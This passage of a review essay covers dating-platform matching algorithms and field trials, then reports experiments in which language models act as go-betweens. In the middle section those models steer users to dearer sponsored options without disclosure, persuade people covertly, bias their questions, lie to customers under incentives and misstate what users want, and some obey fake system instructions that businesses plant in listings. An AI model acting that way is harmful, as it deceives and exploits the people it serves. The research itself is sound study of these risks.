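Abeliuk and colleagues measure the damage with the price of anarchy, a term from game theory for what a group loses when someone pursues their own interests. Here it is the worst-case ratio of the total value of users' matches under the selfish algorithm to the highest total the platform could have achieved. They prove a lower bound on this ratio that depends on how likely people are to return after matches of different quality, but not on the number of users. The bound stays the same if the platform has to match people as they arrive.

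In the example, the floor is about 0.18. It doesn't fall as the platform grows, whereas the proven limit on losses from steering in D'Amico-Wong and colleagues' model grew with the market. But the guarantee isn't very reassuring, because the platform could still destroy about 82% of the value.

Competition helps more. Suppose someone who wants to date again may either return to the same platform or go to a rival. If 11% of the rival's users come back each period, the platform keeps the most people active by offering matches worth 0.7. If only 1% come back, it should offer matches worth 0.9. As the chance of winning people back approaches zero, the platform's best policy approaches offering the best match for the user.

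This result assumes that people use one platform at a time and leave when their matches disappoint them. It also assumes that the rival has a different owner, which isn't the case when someone leaves Tinder for Hinge.

### Slot machines in place of partners

Abeliuk and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, for what they called an interplanetary mining game. The computer assigned each player a planet. Planets differed in how much they paid on average, and each planet's payments varied from round to round, so players needed several rounds to judge one. In each of ten rounds, a player could stay, ask for a new planet, or leave the game and collect 6 cents for every remaining round. Staying represented being in a relationship, asking for a new planet represented going back to the dating app, and leaving the game represented giving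 up on the app.

Players were in groups of three with 13 planets available, and two members of a group couldn't occupy the same planet at once. Some planets paid well for almost everyone, so there was competition for them. The computer had access to the average payments. In half the groups, it assigned planets to maximize the players' total earnings. In the other half, it maximized requests for a new planet, using players' past choices to estimate how often people asked again after each level of payment.

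Good planets were rare in the first study (113 players), more common in the second (87 players), and most common in the third (87 players). In all three, the selfish algorithm produced at least 50% more requests for a new planet. Players also earned less under it than they would have under random assignment, and they earned up to twice as much under the algorithm that maximized earnings as under the selfish one. Yet players under the selfish algorithm were not significantly more likely to leave. The loss in earnings was smaller when good planets were common, but the increase in requests stayed about the same.

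When good planets were scarce, players under the selfish algorithm earned on average what they would have received by leaving at the start. The algorithm had no information about the 6-cent payment. It had learned only which payments led people to click again, and this was enough to keep earnings near the lowest level people would accept. A dating company that trained its matchmaker to increase return visits could get a similar result without anyone deciding to offer mediocre matches.

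The players didn't behave quite as the model assumes. Many who earned less than 6 cents a round asked for another planet instead of taking the guaranteed payment, and the chance of asking again didn't follow the smooth curve that the proof requires. The game also had no rival platform, so it didn't test the prediction about competition.

The planets, which worked like slot machines, differ from people in bigger ways. They accepted every player, so the game left out the other person's choice, which is half of the matching problem. The computer had each planet's average payout, but a dating platform can only roughly predict how two people will get on, so it can't precisely target a mediocre relationship. A disappointing relationship can also take up a year of someone's life, while a disappointing planet cost a player a few cents. People might therefore leave a dating service much sooner than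 they left the game, or warn their friends about it. The experiment shows that an algorithm can hold people back without driving them away if it can predict their reactions well, but it doesn't show whether any dating service does this.

### Paid features given away free

Researchers working with live services have mostly changed one feature at a time. Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2016), in *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, worked with a large North American site that normally told users who had visited their profile. Subscribers to a package costing roughly $15 a month could browse anonymously. The site gave anonymous browsing free for a month to 50,000 of 100,000 randomly selected new users.

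Women who could browse anonymously looked at 14% more profiles, and men at 8% more. But the women's matches fell by 14%, from 4.1 to 3.5 in the month. Men's matches fell by 6%, which could have been chance. A match meant that two people had exchanged at least three messages, which is stricter than a mutual like.

Matches fell because a visible profile visit signals interest. Women seldom sent the first message, and about three quarters of their matches began with a message from a man. When men could no longer see that a woman had looked at their profile, fewer of them wrote to her. Matches started by the other person fell by 18.5% for women and 24.7% for men, while matches that users started themselves hardly changed. The people they matched with were no more attractive, judging by other users' ratings.

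The site was therefore selling a feature that gave women fewer matches. This wasn't necessarily deceptive, since the roughly 1% of users who paid for the package may have valued privacy more than an extra conversation. But a subscriber who hoped anonymity would help her find someone had no way to tell that she was receiving fewer messages because of it.

*So, Who Likes You?* (2023), which Bapna and Ramaprasad also co-wrote, reports the opposite result for a different paid feature. A major North American platform let a random group of users see who had liked them. Women in this group sent 7.4% more messages and had 14.4% more matches, and men had 11.5% more matches. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also reports an increase in matches, but it uses data from the same 2016 experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

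Yoo and colleagues concentrate on 15,805 users who looked at profiles one at a time in the mobile app. The feature put a heart on the profile of anyone who had already liked the user. Without it, users had to like someone first to find out whether that person had liked them. A match required four messages. Women's first messages to people who had already liked them led to an average of 0.41 matches in the month with the feature, compared with 0.32 without it. For men, the average rose from 0.25 to 0.28.

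The information encouraged people to write to someone they would otherwise have thought out of reach. Their matches with people who had liked them were also more varied, with an average age gap of 4.5 years, compared with 4.1 without the feature, and 61% were between people of different races, compared with 57%. The people who benefited seem to have been making the mistake described earlier, passing over someone attractive because they thought they had no chance.

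The effect may depend on who did the liking. Ramaprasad told Maryland Smith Research, in *Knowing “Who Likes You” Changes the Online Dating Game* (2022), that interest from an attractive person can give someone the confidence to look at more profiles, while interest from someone they find unattractive can discourage them.

Extra conversations don't necessarily lead to much better partners. Yoo and colleagues estimated users' preferences and simulated matches under deferred acceptance. With women proposing, the feature moved the average partner up a man's ranking by 1.1 percentage points and up a woman's by 2.3.

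This is better evidence of rationing than anything in the slot machine game. The platform had information that would have produced more matches, and it normally reserved it for paying users. It did so openly, and the subscriptions helped fund a free service. We also can't tell from the experiment what would happen if everyone had the feature, because it involved fewer than 1% of the platform's users. Some of their additional matches may have been with people who would otherwise have matched with someone else. Showing people everything may not be the best policy either. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) mentions a study by Huang and colleagues (2022) that improved matching in a dating market by controlling what users learned about demand.

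### Choosing each day's profiles

In *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022) worked with a major American dating app to test a new algorithm for choosing whom users see. The app showed each person three to nine profiles a day. In two field experiments, the new algorithm produced at least 27% more matches (mutual likes) than the company's existing one.

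The algorithm estimates how likely two people are to log in and like each other. It fills each user's list first with suitable people who have already liked them. If Ann and Ben would each like the other with probability 0.3, the chance of a match is 0.09 before either has seen the other, but it rises to 0.3 once Ben has liked Ann. Rios and colleagues found that each recent match reduced the chance that a user would like the next profile by at least 3%, so the algorithm gives some priority to people who haven't matched lately.

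The company tried the algorithm in Houston for a week in August 2020 and kept the old one in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth. Rios and colleagues compared the change in Houston with the change in the other two cities, a method called difference-in-differences. If matches rise by 15 a day in Houston and fall by 5 elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect is 20 matches a day. The actual estimate was 21 extra matches a day, a 29% increase over about 74. Only 41% of the profiles that people in Houston saw came from the new algorithm, so using it for all the profiles might have produced a larger gain. Dallas Innovates' *The Last Word* places the other trial in Austin.

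The app could easily have produced a quarter more matches, but the company probably wasn't holding them back deliberately. It told the researchers that its main objective was to maximize matches, let them try to do better, and later used their algorithm in at least one other large market. Rios and colleagues also prove that finding the best set of profiles is computationally hard, so a well-meaning company could easily fall short.

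We can't infer much about the company's attitude to lasting matches from its enthusiasm, though. Most mutual likes don't end anyone's search, and getting more of them may encourage people to keep using the app. A platform could have adopted this algorithm whether it wanted to prolong searches or shorten them.

### Spreading attention more evenly

An algorithm that maximizes mutual likes can still direct too many people to the same few profiles. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this congestion on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that more than 1.5 million people have joined. Men send most of the first likes there, so the algorithm treats them as proposers and women as receivers.

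CoupLink's existing system estimates four probabilities for each pair: that the man logs in, that he likes the woman, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. It multiplies them to get the chance of a match and, with some adjustments, shows each man the women with the highest chances. A woman who logs in often and likes most men back therefore appears on many men's lists.

Sekiya and colleagues call a mutual like a "date", although the two people may never meet. To account for congestion, they count "effective dates". If several men match with a woman on the same day, they assume that she picks one at random to get to know better, and only that match counts. For a woman who expects μ matches a day, the expected number of effective dates is

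1 − e^(−μ)

A woman who expects five matches a day has 0.99 effective dates, and one who expects half a match has 0.39. If the platform moves one expected match from the first woman to the second, the first loses about 0.01 effective dates and the second gains 0.38. Even if the second woman gains only half a match because she is less likely to like men back, total effective dates still rise by about 0.23.

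Their solution, exposure-constrained deferred acceptance, limits each woman's expected matches. Plain deferred acceptance could limit how many men see her profile, but this matters little to her because she notices only the likes and matches that follow. With a limit of 1.5 expected matches a day, the platform could show her to ten men who each have a 15% chance of matching with her, or to 150 men who each have a 1% chance.

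1. The platform lists every possible pair, starting with the one most likely to match.
2. It goes down the list and recommends each woman to each man, unless his daily list is full or she has reached her limit.
3. If a recommendation would take her just over the limit, the platform makes it with a reduced probability.

This gives the same result as having the men propose, because the platform uses the chance of a match as both people's ranking of each other. But people don't rank partners by how likely a match is. A man may prefer a woman who probably won't answer, and the procedure would still rank a likelier match above her. In Gale and Shapley's setting, matches are guaranteed to be stable and honesty is guaranteed to be safe, but these guarantees therefore don't carry over to what CoupLink's users want. Sekiya and colleagues don't consider them essential for recommendations.

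They first simulated the procedure with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using CoupLink's own predictions.

| Simulated daily result | Existing system | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matches per man | 0.118 | 0.093 |
| Effective dates per man | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Women with at least one match | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Men with at least one match | 4.9% | 4.0% |

Total matches fell by 21%, while effective dates rose by 7%. More women had a match, but the number of men with one fell by nearly a fifth. Whether this is an improvement depends on the value of a match with a very popular woman. Most of the lost matches were worth little if she can pursue only one man a day, but the men lost something of value if she can talk to several.

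### The trial in Kanto

CoupLink applied the limit of 1.5 expected matches a day in the Kanto region, around Tokyo, from 13 to 26 January 2026. Kansai and Tokai, which include Osaka and Nagoya, kept the existing system. The trial's registration, which has the same title (Komatsu, 2026), lists 4,438 men and 11,685 women in the treated area and 2,342 men and 9,122 women in the control area.

The trial compared regions because changing the algorithm for half the men in a city would also affect the other half. If the algorithm stopped showing a popular woman to the treated men, she would have more time for the rest, and the control group would benefit from the treatment. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) notes that trials on dating and volunteering platforms often vary the treatment by region for this reason.

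The researchers chose at random which area would get the new algorithm, but with only two areas, this couldn't balance the differences between them. Anything else that changed in Kanto during those two weeks could look like an effect of the algorithm. Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge that the usual significance tests are unreliable here and describe theirs as suggestive.

The table shows the change in Kanto relative to the control area, based on what users did within two weeks of each day's recommendations. Significance levels are in brackets, and results without one were not significant at the 10% level.

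| Outcome | Everyone | Without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per woman | +0.264 (1%) | +0.334 (1%) |
| Matches per man | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective dates per man | +0.002 | +0.003 (5%) |
| Women with at least one match | +0.3 points | +0.5 points (10%) |
| Men with at least one match | −0.1 points | +0.2 points (10%) |
| Messages per woman | −0.004 (10%) | 0.000 |
| Men who sent a message | −0.1 points (10%) | 0.0 points |

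In the full data, women received more likes, but neither women nor men became significantly more likely to have a match, and messaging fell slightly. The gains in matching appear only when Sekiya and colleagues exclude the top 0.1% of "receiver-days" (one woman's results for one day).

Sekiya and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for leaving out the top 0.1% of women in Kanto. Before the trial, these women received 4.6% of all recommendations, about 46 times their share. They liked men back unusually often, but their matches were only about a third as likely as other women's to lead to an exchange of messages. The new algorithm moved attention away from them. If their matches rarely led to conversations, counting the loss of those matches in full would make the algorithm look worse than it was. The results are similar when the researchers leave out the top 0.5% or 1% instead.

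But the algorithm was designed to take likes away from these women, so leaving them out omits much of the losses it caused while still counting the gains for others. The public registration doesn't mention this exclusion. It also lists Gini indexes, a standard measure of inequality, among the main outcomes, but the paper's tables of trial results don't include them.

The improvement in effective dates also adds less than it seems to. Nobody recorded which match a woman pursued, and the calculation counts one effective date for every woman with at least one match that day. As Sekiya and colleagues point out, the measure is therefore largely another way of counting those women.

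The messages are the best test of whether the new matches were better than the ones they replaced. If attention had moved from women who rarely reply to women who do, people should have talked more. They talked slightly less in the full results, and there was no change when the top 0.1% was excluded. The trial is fairly good evidence that the platform can spread likes more evenly with little downside, but it doesn't show that more people got to know each other.

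### What the trials didn't measure

None of the trials on live services recorded whether anyone found a lasting partner. They counted likes, matches and messages, usually over a few weeks. Rios and colleagues measured nothing beyond mutual likes. Bapna and colleagues also measured three-message exchanges, which the site's executives told them accurately predicted a date in person, but the researchers couldn't check this because they couldn't read the messages.

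A trial not much larger than these could measure whether a change to the algorithm helps more users find lasting partners. If 5% of users find one within six months, a trial would need about 42,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase to 5.5%. Bapna and colleagues started with 50,000 in each, although they later excluded many, including inactive accounts. The harder part would be contacting people months after they had left the site and getting enough of them to answer.

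None of the trials reported an effect on revenue, so they can't show whether better matches cost the platform money. Bapna and colleagues provide the closest evidence. In the month after their experiment, the same share of users was active in both groups, even though the women who had browsed anonymously had made fewer matches. If extra matches had led many people to leave the site, the women with more matches should have been less active. But the data can't rule out that some women in one group left because they had met someone, while a similar number in the other left in frustration.

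How much the trials depended on dating companies also matters. Abeliuk and colleagues had support from Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence and didn't need a dating company's cooperation. Sekiya and colleagues had a grant from the Japan Science and Technology Agency and support from LINKBAL, the company behind CoupLink, and MiDATA, which employs one of the researchers. Sekiya and colleagues chose the limit that had produced the most effective dates in their simulations. It affected only a small number of women, so trying it carried little commercial risk. In the North American trials, the platforms provided the users and the data. Bapna and colleagues and Rios and colleagues both agreed not to name their partners, and Rios and colleagues also couldn't disclose some of the business rules their algorithm had to follow.

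These arrangements don't make the results wrong, and one of the trials found that a feature the site was selling reduced women's matches. But companies decide which experiments to allow. A company that knew its algorithm prolonged searches would have little reason to let economists test one that matched people sooner, compare how many people found partners, and publish the effect on its subscriptions.

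## Experiments with language models as go-betweens

Researchers can experiment on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without a dating company's permission. They can write the operator's instructions and count how often the model puts those instructions ahead of the user's interests. Most of these experiments involve flights, books, restaurants or second-hand goods. A few simulate dating or hiring, but none of the experiments described below followed real people whom a language model had introduced to a partner or an employer. Conclusions about matchmaking drawn from them are therefore mostly inference.

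A matchmaker that talks, such as Bumble's Bee, can argue for a candidate instead of just showing a profile. Its operator gives it instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users don't normally see. *AISPA* (2026) audits the system prompts of 88 AI products and gives this example of an instruction that works against users: "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". A dating company could just as easily tell its matchmaker to favour members who have bought a boost.

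### Instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

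In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The last column of the table shows how often the model then failed to make the sponsorship clear, averaged over the versions of the test.

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Didn't make the sponsorship clear |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
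| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of these five models, the one that favoured sponsors most was also the most open about it, and the one that favoured them least was the least open. Disclosure therefore doesn't reliably show whose interests a model serves. *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of business advice, describes models that openly cited an executive's bonus as a reason for their recommendation.

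When Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20%, it affected the models less consistently than the cost to the user did, so the models weren't calculating what would earn the company most. Hagiu and Jullien's intermediary sends people to the wrong shop only if the extra fees outweigh the loss of customers. A language model with a vague hint in its system prompt may not make that comparison, so it could steer people more than is good even for the platform.

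Models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. But when the sponsor was a payday lender and the user was in financial trouble, every model shown for that test except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the loans at least 60% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but models may make them in other settings. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that a customer-service model knew what a customer was entitled to, then gave the model an incentive to say otherwise. The 18 models lied at rates that varied widely between model families, and training for honesty reduced the lying.

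Operators can't always make an assistant put the customer first by instructing it to. When the system prompt told the flight-booking models to consider only the customer's interests, most shifted towards the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models, and users had more success. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations by the ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The paper also found that small choices in how to score the replies could shift a result by tens of percentage points, so the exact rates in these studies deserve less trust than the general pattern. The table worked because the model had both flights to compare and one was plainly cheaper. Someone using a dating app can't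 ask for a table of people the platform has left out, and has no price by which to compare the rest.

### Whether people notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect on real people. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five models (DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2). The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

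| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people, with anyone who noticed nothing counted as zero. When the model tried to persuade people without a warning, only 22% reported any bias.

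Showing the sponsored books first made little difference to how often people chose them, but having the models argue for them more than doubled that rate. If the same is true of dating, a platform that replaces its feed with a conversation gains much more influence over whom people choose. The models praised the sponsored books and described the others briefly, with more warnings. People's choices were more closely associated with how the models treated the other books than with the praise. A matchmaker could treat competing candidates the same way, for example by saying only that someone seems nice but lives rather far away.

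The labels may have helped a little, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points.

It's less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. People could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive model kept theirs about as often as everyone else. But roughly two thirds of all participants preferred the dollar, so most can't have cared much which book they had picked. People might resist more when choosing a partner, but agreeing to look at a profile or meet for a drink is also a small decision, and a dating platform needs only enough of those to keep a subscription going. The platform has to persuade two people instead of one, although an AI matchmaker talks to both.

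### Questions that lead to the wrong person

A matchmaker can also steer people through the questions it asks. Suppose Ann cares most about finding someone who wants children, then about travel, and least about music. Dan wants children, Carl loves travel, and they are equally musical. The platform earns more if Ann meets Carl, so its assistant asks whether travel or music matters more to her. She truthfully says travel. A separate system, which has no information about the payment, then recommends Carl.

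In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested this method on simulated shoppers choosing between two products. GPT-6 Sol asked one question, and the same model, without information about the sponsorship, then used the answer to recommend a product. When the questioner had only a mild hint that the platform would benefit from one product, none of the 40 recommendations changed. When Li told the questioner to leave out the rival product's main strength, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. The shopper was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

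The mild hint may have failed here because it went only to the model asking the question, whereas in the flight test it went to the model making the recommendation. It may also have failed because GPT-6 Sol is newer than the models in that test. Li's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations in which the questioner had left out the rival's strength. It found that every recommendation was consistent with what the shopper had said, but that all 20 questions missed the real trade-off. An auditor of a talking matchmaker would therefore need to check what the matchmaker didn't ask, as well as whether its recommendations fit the answers.

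Conversations can also reveal what people would pay. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for a consumer described to it in words. The seller's side could estimate the consumer's willingness to pay from the dialogue alone, and its estimate rose by nearly $1 for every extra $1 the consumer would pay. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions in the prompt can't prevent this, because the agent gives the information away by representing the person faithfully.

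In Gieselmann's model, a platform that could charge each type of user the full value of a match had no reason to delay, but its users gained nothing. A matchmaker that learned from conversation what a partner was worth to Ann could move closer to that outcome, matching her faster and charging her much more. If the price were capped, the same information could help it predict how long she would keep paying.

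How a platform earns money may affect how much it asks people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes theoretical work in which a platform that wants as many sales as possible may ask little, while one that earns commission may ask more because asking more raises prices.

### Agents that search and bargain for people

In other experiments, each side has its own agent, a language model that acts for one person or business. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. If the dish costs $11 on average, a meal that meets every requirement is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it is $12 better off. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $10.

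When the market gave each customer's agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of search results was longer. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

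The agents also had a strong bias towards the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias, choosing the first offer from a contractor 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Receivers in deferred acceptance wait until the proposals end before they commit, but these agents tended to accept an offer immediately. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but the customer misses a better one if it arrives later.

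Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes, not to conflicting interests; nobody had told the agents to favour a business. But a platform could profit from such mistakes. If it controls whose offer arrives first, it can steer even an agent whose goal is to serve the customer.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the models by putting fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o and some smaller models often sent all their payments to businesses that used disguised instructions. Participants also write the dating profiles and CVs that a matchmaker reads. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) included recruitment in its tests and found that irrelevant cues attached to weaker options could lead capable models to pass over the best one.

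In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, had Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded real belongings for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

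Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They were judging deals that were never carried out, though, because only a market in which everyone had Opus led to real exchanges. A dating service that sold a better agent to subscribers might put free users at a similar disadvantage without their realizing it, although finding a partner isn't a contest over price.

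The outcome may also depend on which side has the better agent. In price negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the choice of the seller's model affected the outcome more than the choice of the buyer's. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 1,049 games in which one agent held something the other wanted. If hiring works the same way, an applicant has less to gain from a good agent than an employer does.

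Agents can also misrepresent the people they speak for. One agent in Anthropic's market apologized for a late reply with a made-up excuse about being busy moving into a new place. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a user called a target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Agents did this more often when the user took part in the conversation, and it did little to improve the deals. On a dating service, the first error would mislead a possible partner, and the second would turn a preference into a dealbreaker, ruling out people the user would have been glad to meet.

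### Predicting and computing matches

Tests from 2025 found language models unreliable at finding stable matchings from preference lists. *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested seven models, and all struggled with the hardest cases, although the more advanced models did better on easy and medium ones. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) found that when each college could admit several students, even models trained to reason had difficulty producing stable matchings. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. They also matter little in practice, because a platform can run deferred acceptance as a short computer program instead of asking a language model to work through the steps.

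Knowing what to put in the lists is much harder. *Love First, Know Later* (2025) tries to predict compatibility by using language models to simulate a speed date between two people. A third model reads the conversation and rates the couple from 0 to 10, after seeing five examples of pairs who matched and five who didn't. The simulated date can't reveal anything about a person that isn't already in their description or in the model's general knowledge of people. Predicting who will match after a speed date is also very different from predicting who will stay together.

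*From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulates a dating market of 50 men and 50 women. It compares Gale and Shapley's procedure with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as a central matchmaker, and with agents who discover whom they like only by meeting them. A language model also scores how much each person likes each of the others. The comparison can therefore show which procedure uses those scores best, but how well the results apply to real couples depends on how closely the scores reflect real people's tastes.

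Work on hiring is at a similar stage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares deferred acceptance with free negotiation among agents in simulated job and school markets. It is presented as the first systematic study of how such agents behave in matching markets. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tests whether the same applicants get through when the employer and the candidate have separate agents as when a single model reads both the CV and the job description. This tests only consistency, and a system could pass while consistently choosing people who don't suit the job.

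## What usage data from dating services show

Dating services record whom people looked at, whom they wrote to and who answered. Researchers have used these records to work out what people want and how well a service's matches suit them. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, concluded that one site's users did about as well by searching on their own as they would have under a central matchmaker.

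### A site that left the search to its users

Their data cover 5,787 users in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. Users entered an age range and a location, browsed the profiles that came up, and wrote to anyone they liked. They had to subscribe before sending a first email, but anyone could reply. The site didn't intervene in who met whom.

Hitsch and colleagues inferred people's preferences from these first emails. If a man looked at two profiles and wrote to only one of the women, they assumed he preferred her. They used about 439,000 such decisions to estimate how much men and women cared about age, looks, height, income, education and other traits.

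However attractive users were themselves, they were more likely to write to someone with a better-looking photo. This suggests that expecting a rejection did not stop them from writing to people they wanted, even though 71% of men's first emails got no reply. If it had, first emails would not be a reliable guide to users' preferences. Allowing for the chance of a reply also barely changed the estimates of those preferences.

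A simulation then ran deferred acceptance on the estimated preferences, and its matches were compared with the site's real ones, which were pairs who had exchanged contact details or suggested meeting. The correlation between partners' ages was 0.70 in both. For education, it was 0.12 in the real matches and 0.15 in the simulated ones. The simulation did worse on looks, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.31 in the real matches. Which side proposed made almost no difference.

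Hitsch and colleagues also checked where each person's partner stood in that person's estimated ranking, because couples can look similar on average even if many individuals could have done better. Deferred acceptance seemed to move men's partners up by 4.6% of the list and women's by 3.8%. But the estimates leave out private reasons for liking someone. If a man wrote to a woman because her profile made him laugh, he ranks her higher than estimated. To measure this error, the researchers treated one simulated set of matches as the real one and compared it with others. The apparent gain was 8.3% for men and 7.6% for women, although the true gain was zero, so the error was large enough to explain the whole improvement.

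It was also large enough to hide a moderate loss. The comparison includes only people who found at least one match, and it counts only the best match for those who had several. If a platform prolonged searches, much of the harm would fall on people who had not yet found anyone, whom this test leaves out.

The site sold subscriptions, so it had the usual reason to prolong searches, but it had few ways to do so because users could browse the profiles themselves. The finding suggests that subscriptions do limited harm to users on such a site. It also suggests that a matchmaking algorithm would have added little, at least for the people who found matches.

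Neither conclusion readily applies to an app that decides whom users see. Hitsch and colleagues rely on a theorem by Hiroyuki Adachi, who showed that when searching takes almost no time or effort, people who search for themselves end up in stable matchings. An app that puts Ann's best prospect behind 500 other profiles makes her search slow. A later app showed random profiles one at a time. Removing every obstacle to search there would have given men partners 9.9 percentage points higher in their rankings, and women partners 3.5 points higher in theirs, according to *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study described above.

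### Writing to people further up the ranking

*Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (Bruch and Newman, 2018) examines first messages on a free dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle in January 2014. Most people received no more than a handful. One 30-year-old woman in New York received 1,504 that month, or about one every half hour.

Bruch and Newman ranked users with PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages, which gives a message more weight if the sender is in demand. On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. A man in the middle of the men's ranking who did this would write to women ranked above three quarters of the others. Men were more than twice as likely to get a reply from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, and the reply rate from higher-ranked women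 never exceeded 21%.

People who pursued partners more desirable than themselves sent fewer messages but wrote more in each, sometimes twice as much. Writing more made little difference to whether they got a reply.

This is a good market for a platform that sells visibility, because many customers want to reach people who rarely answer them, and writing better messages doesn't help much. Whether a paid boost would help depends on why they got no answer. If the woman with 1,504 messages never saw a man's message, moving it to the top gives him a chance. If she saw it and wasn't interested, he has paid for nothing, and he may pay again because he can't tell which happened. The platform can also sell the same boost to his rivals, and then none of them gains an advantage over the others.

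The ranking may partly reflect the site's own choices, since people who appear higher in search results probably receive more messages. A platform could make someone popular by showing them often, then cite that popularity as the reason for showing them.

### Recommending popular people more often

A study of a South Korean service largely avoids this problem because it measures popularity by the average score, from 1 to 5, that users give the people they are shown. Çeldir (2023) describes the study, done with Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang, in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*. The service sends each user two cards a day, each with a photo and a few facts. Users can open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person can accept or ignore. Users pay to open cards and send messages, but not to accept messages.

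Across about 239,000 users and 15 months, each extra point on a user's score was associated with 64% more recommendations, after controlling for age, gender and several other traits. The service favoured popular women, even though they accepted only 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women.

Çeldir and the co-authors use a model with three stages to explain why a platform might do this.

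1. The platform decides what share of the women it shows to men will be popular ones.
2. Users decide whether to pay to send a message, taking into account how likely the other person is to accept.
3. Recipients decide which messages to accept. Popular women have better alternatives, so they are choosier. Everyone becomes choosier as messages pile up.

Suppose messages don't pile up and the fee is too small to put anyone off. Men value a popular woman at 1 on average and another woman at 0.5. Popular women accept 30% of messages and the others accept 50%. A man writes to a woman if the chance that she accepts, multiplied by her value to him, is greater than the value of his alternative. The values of men's alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

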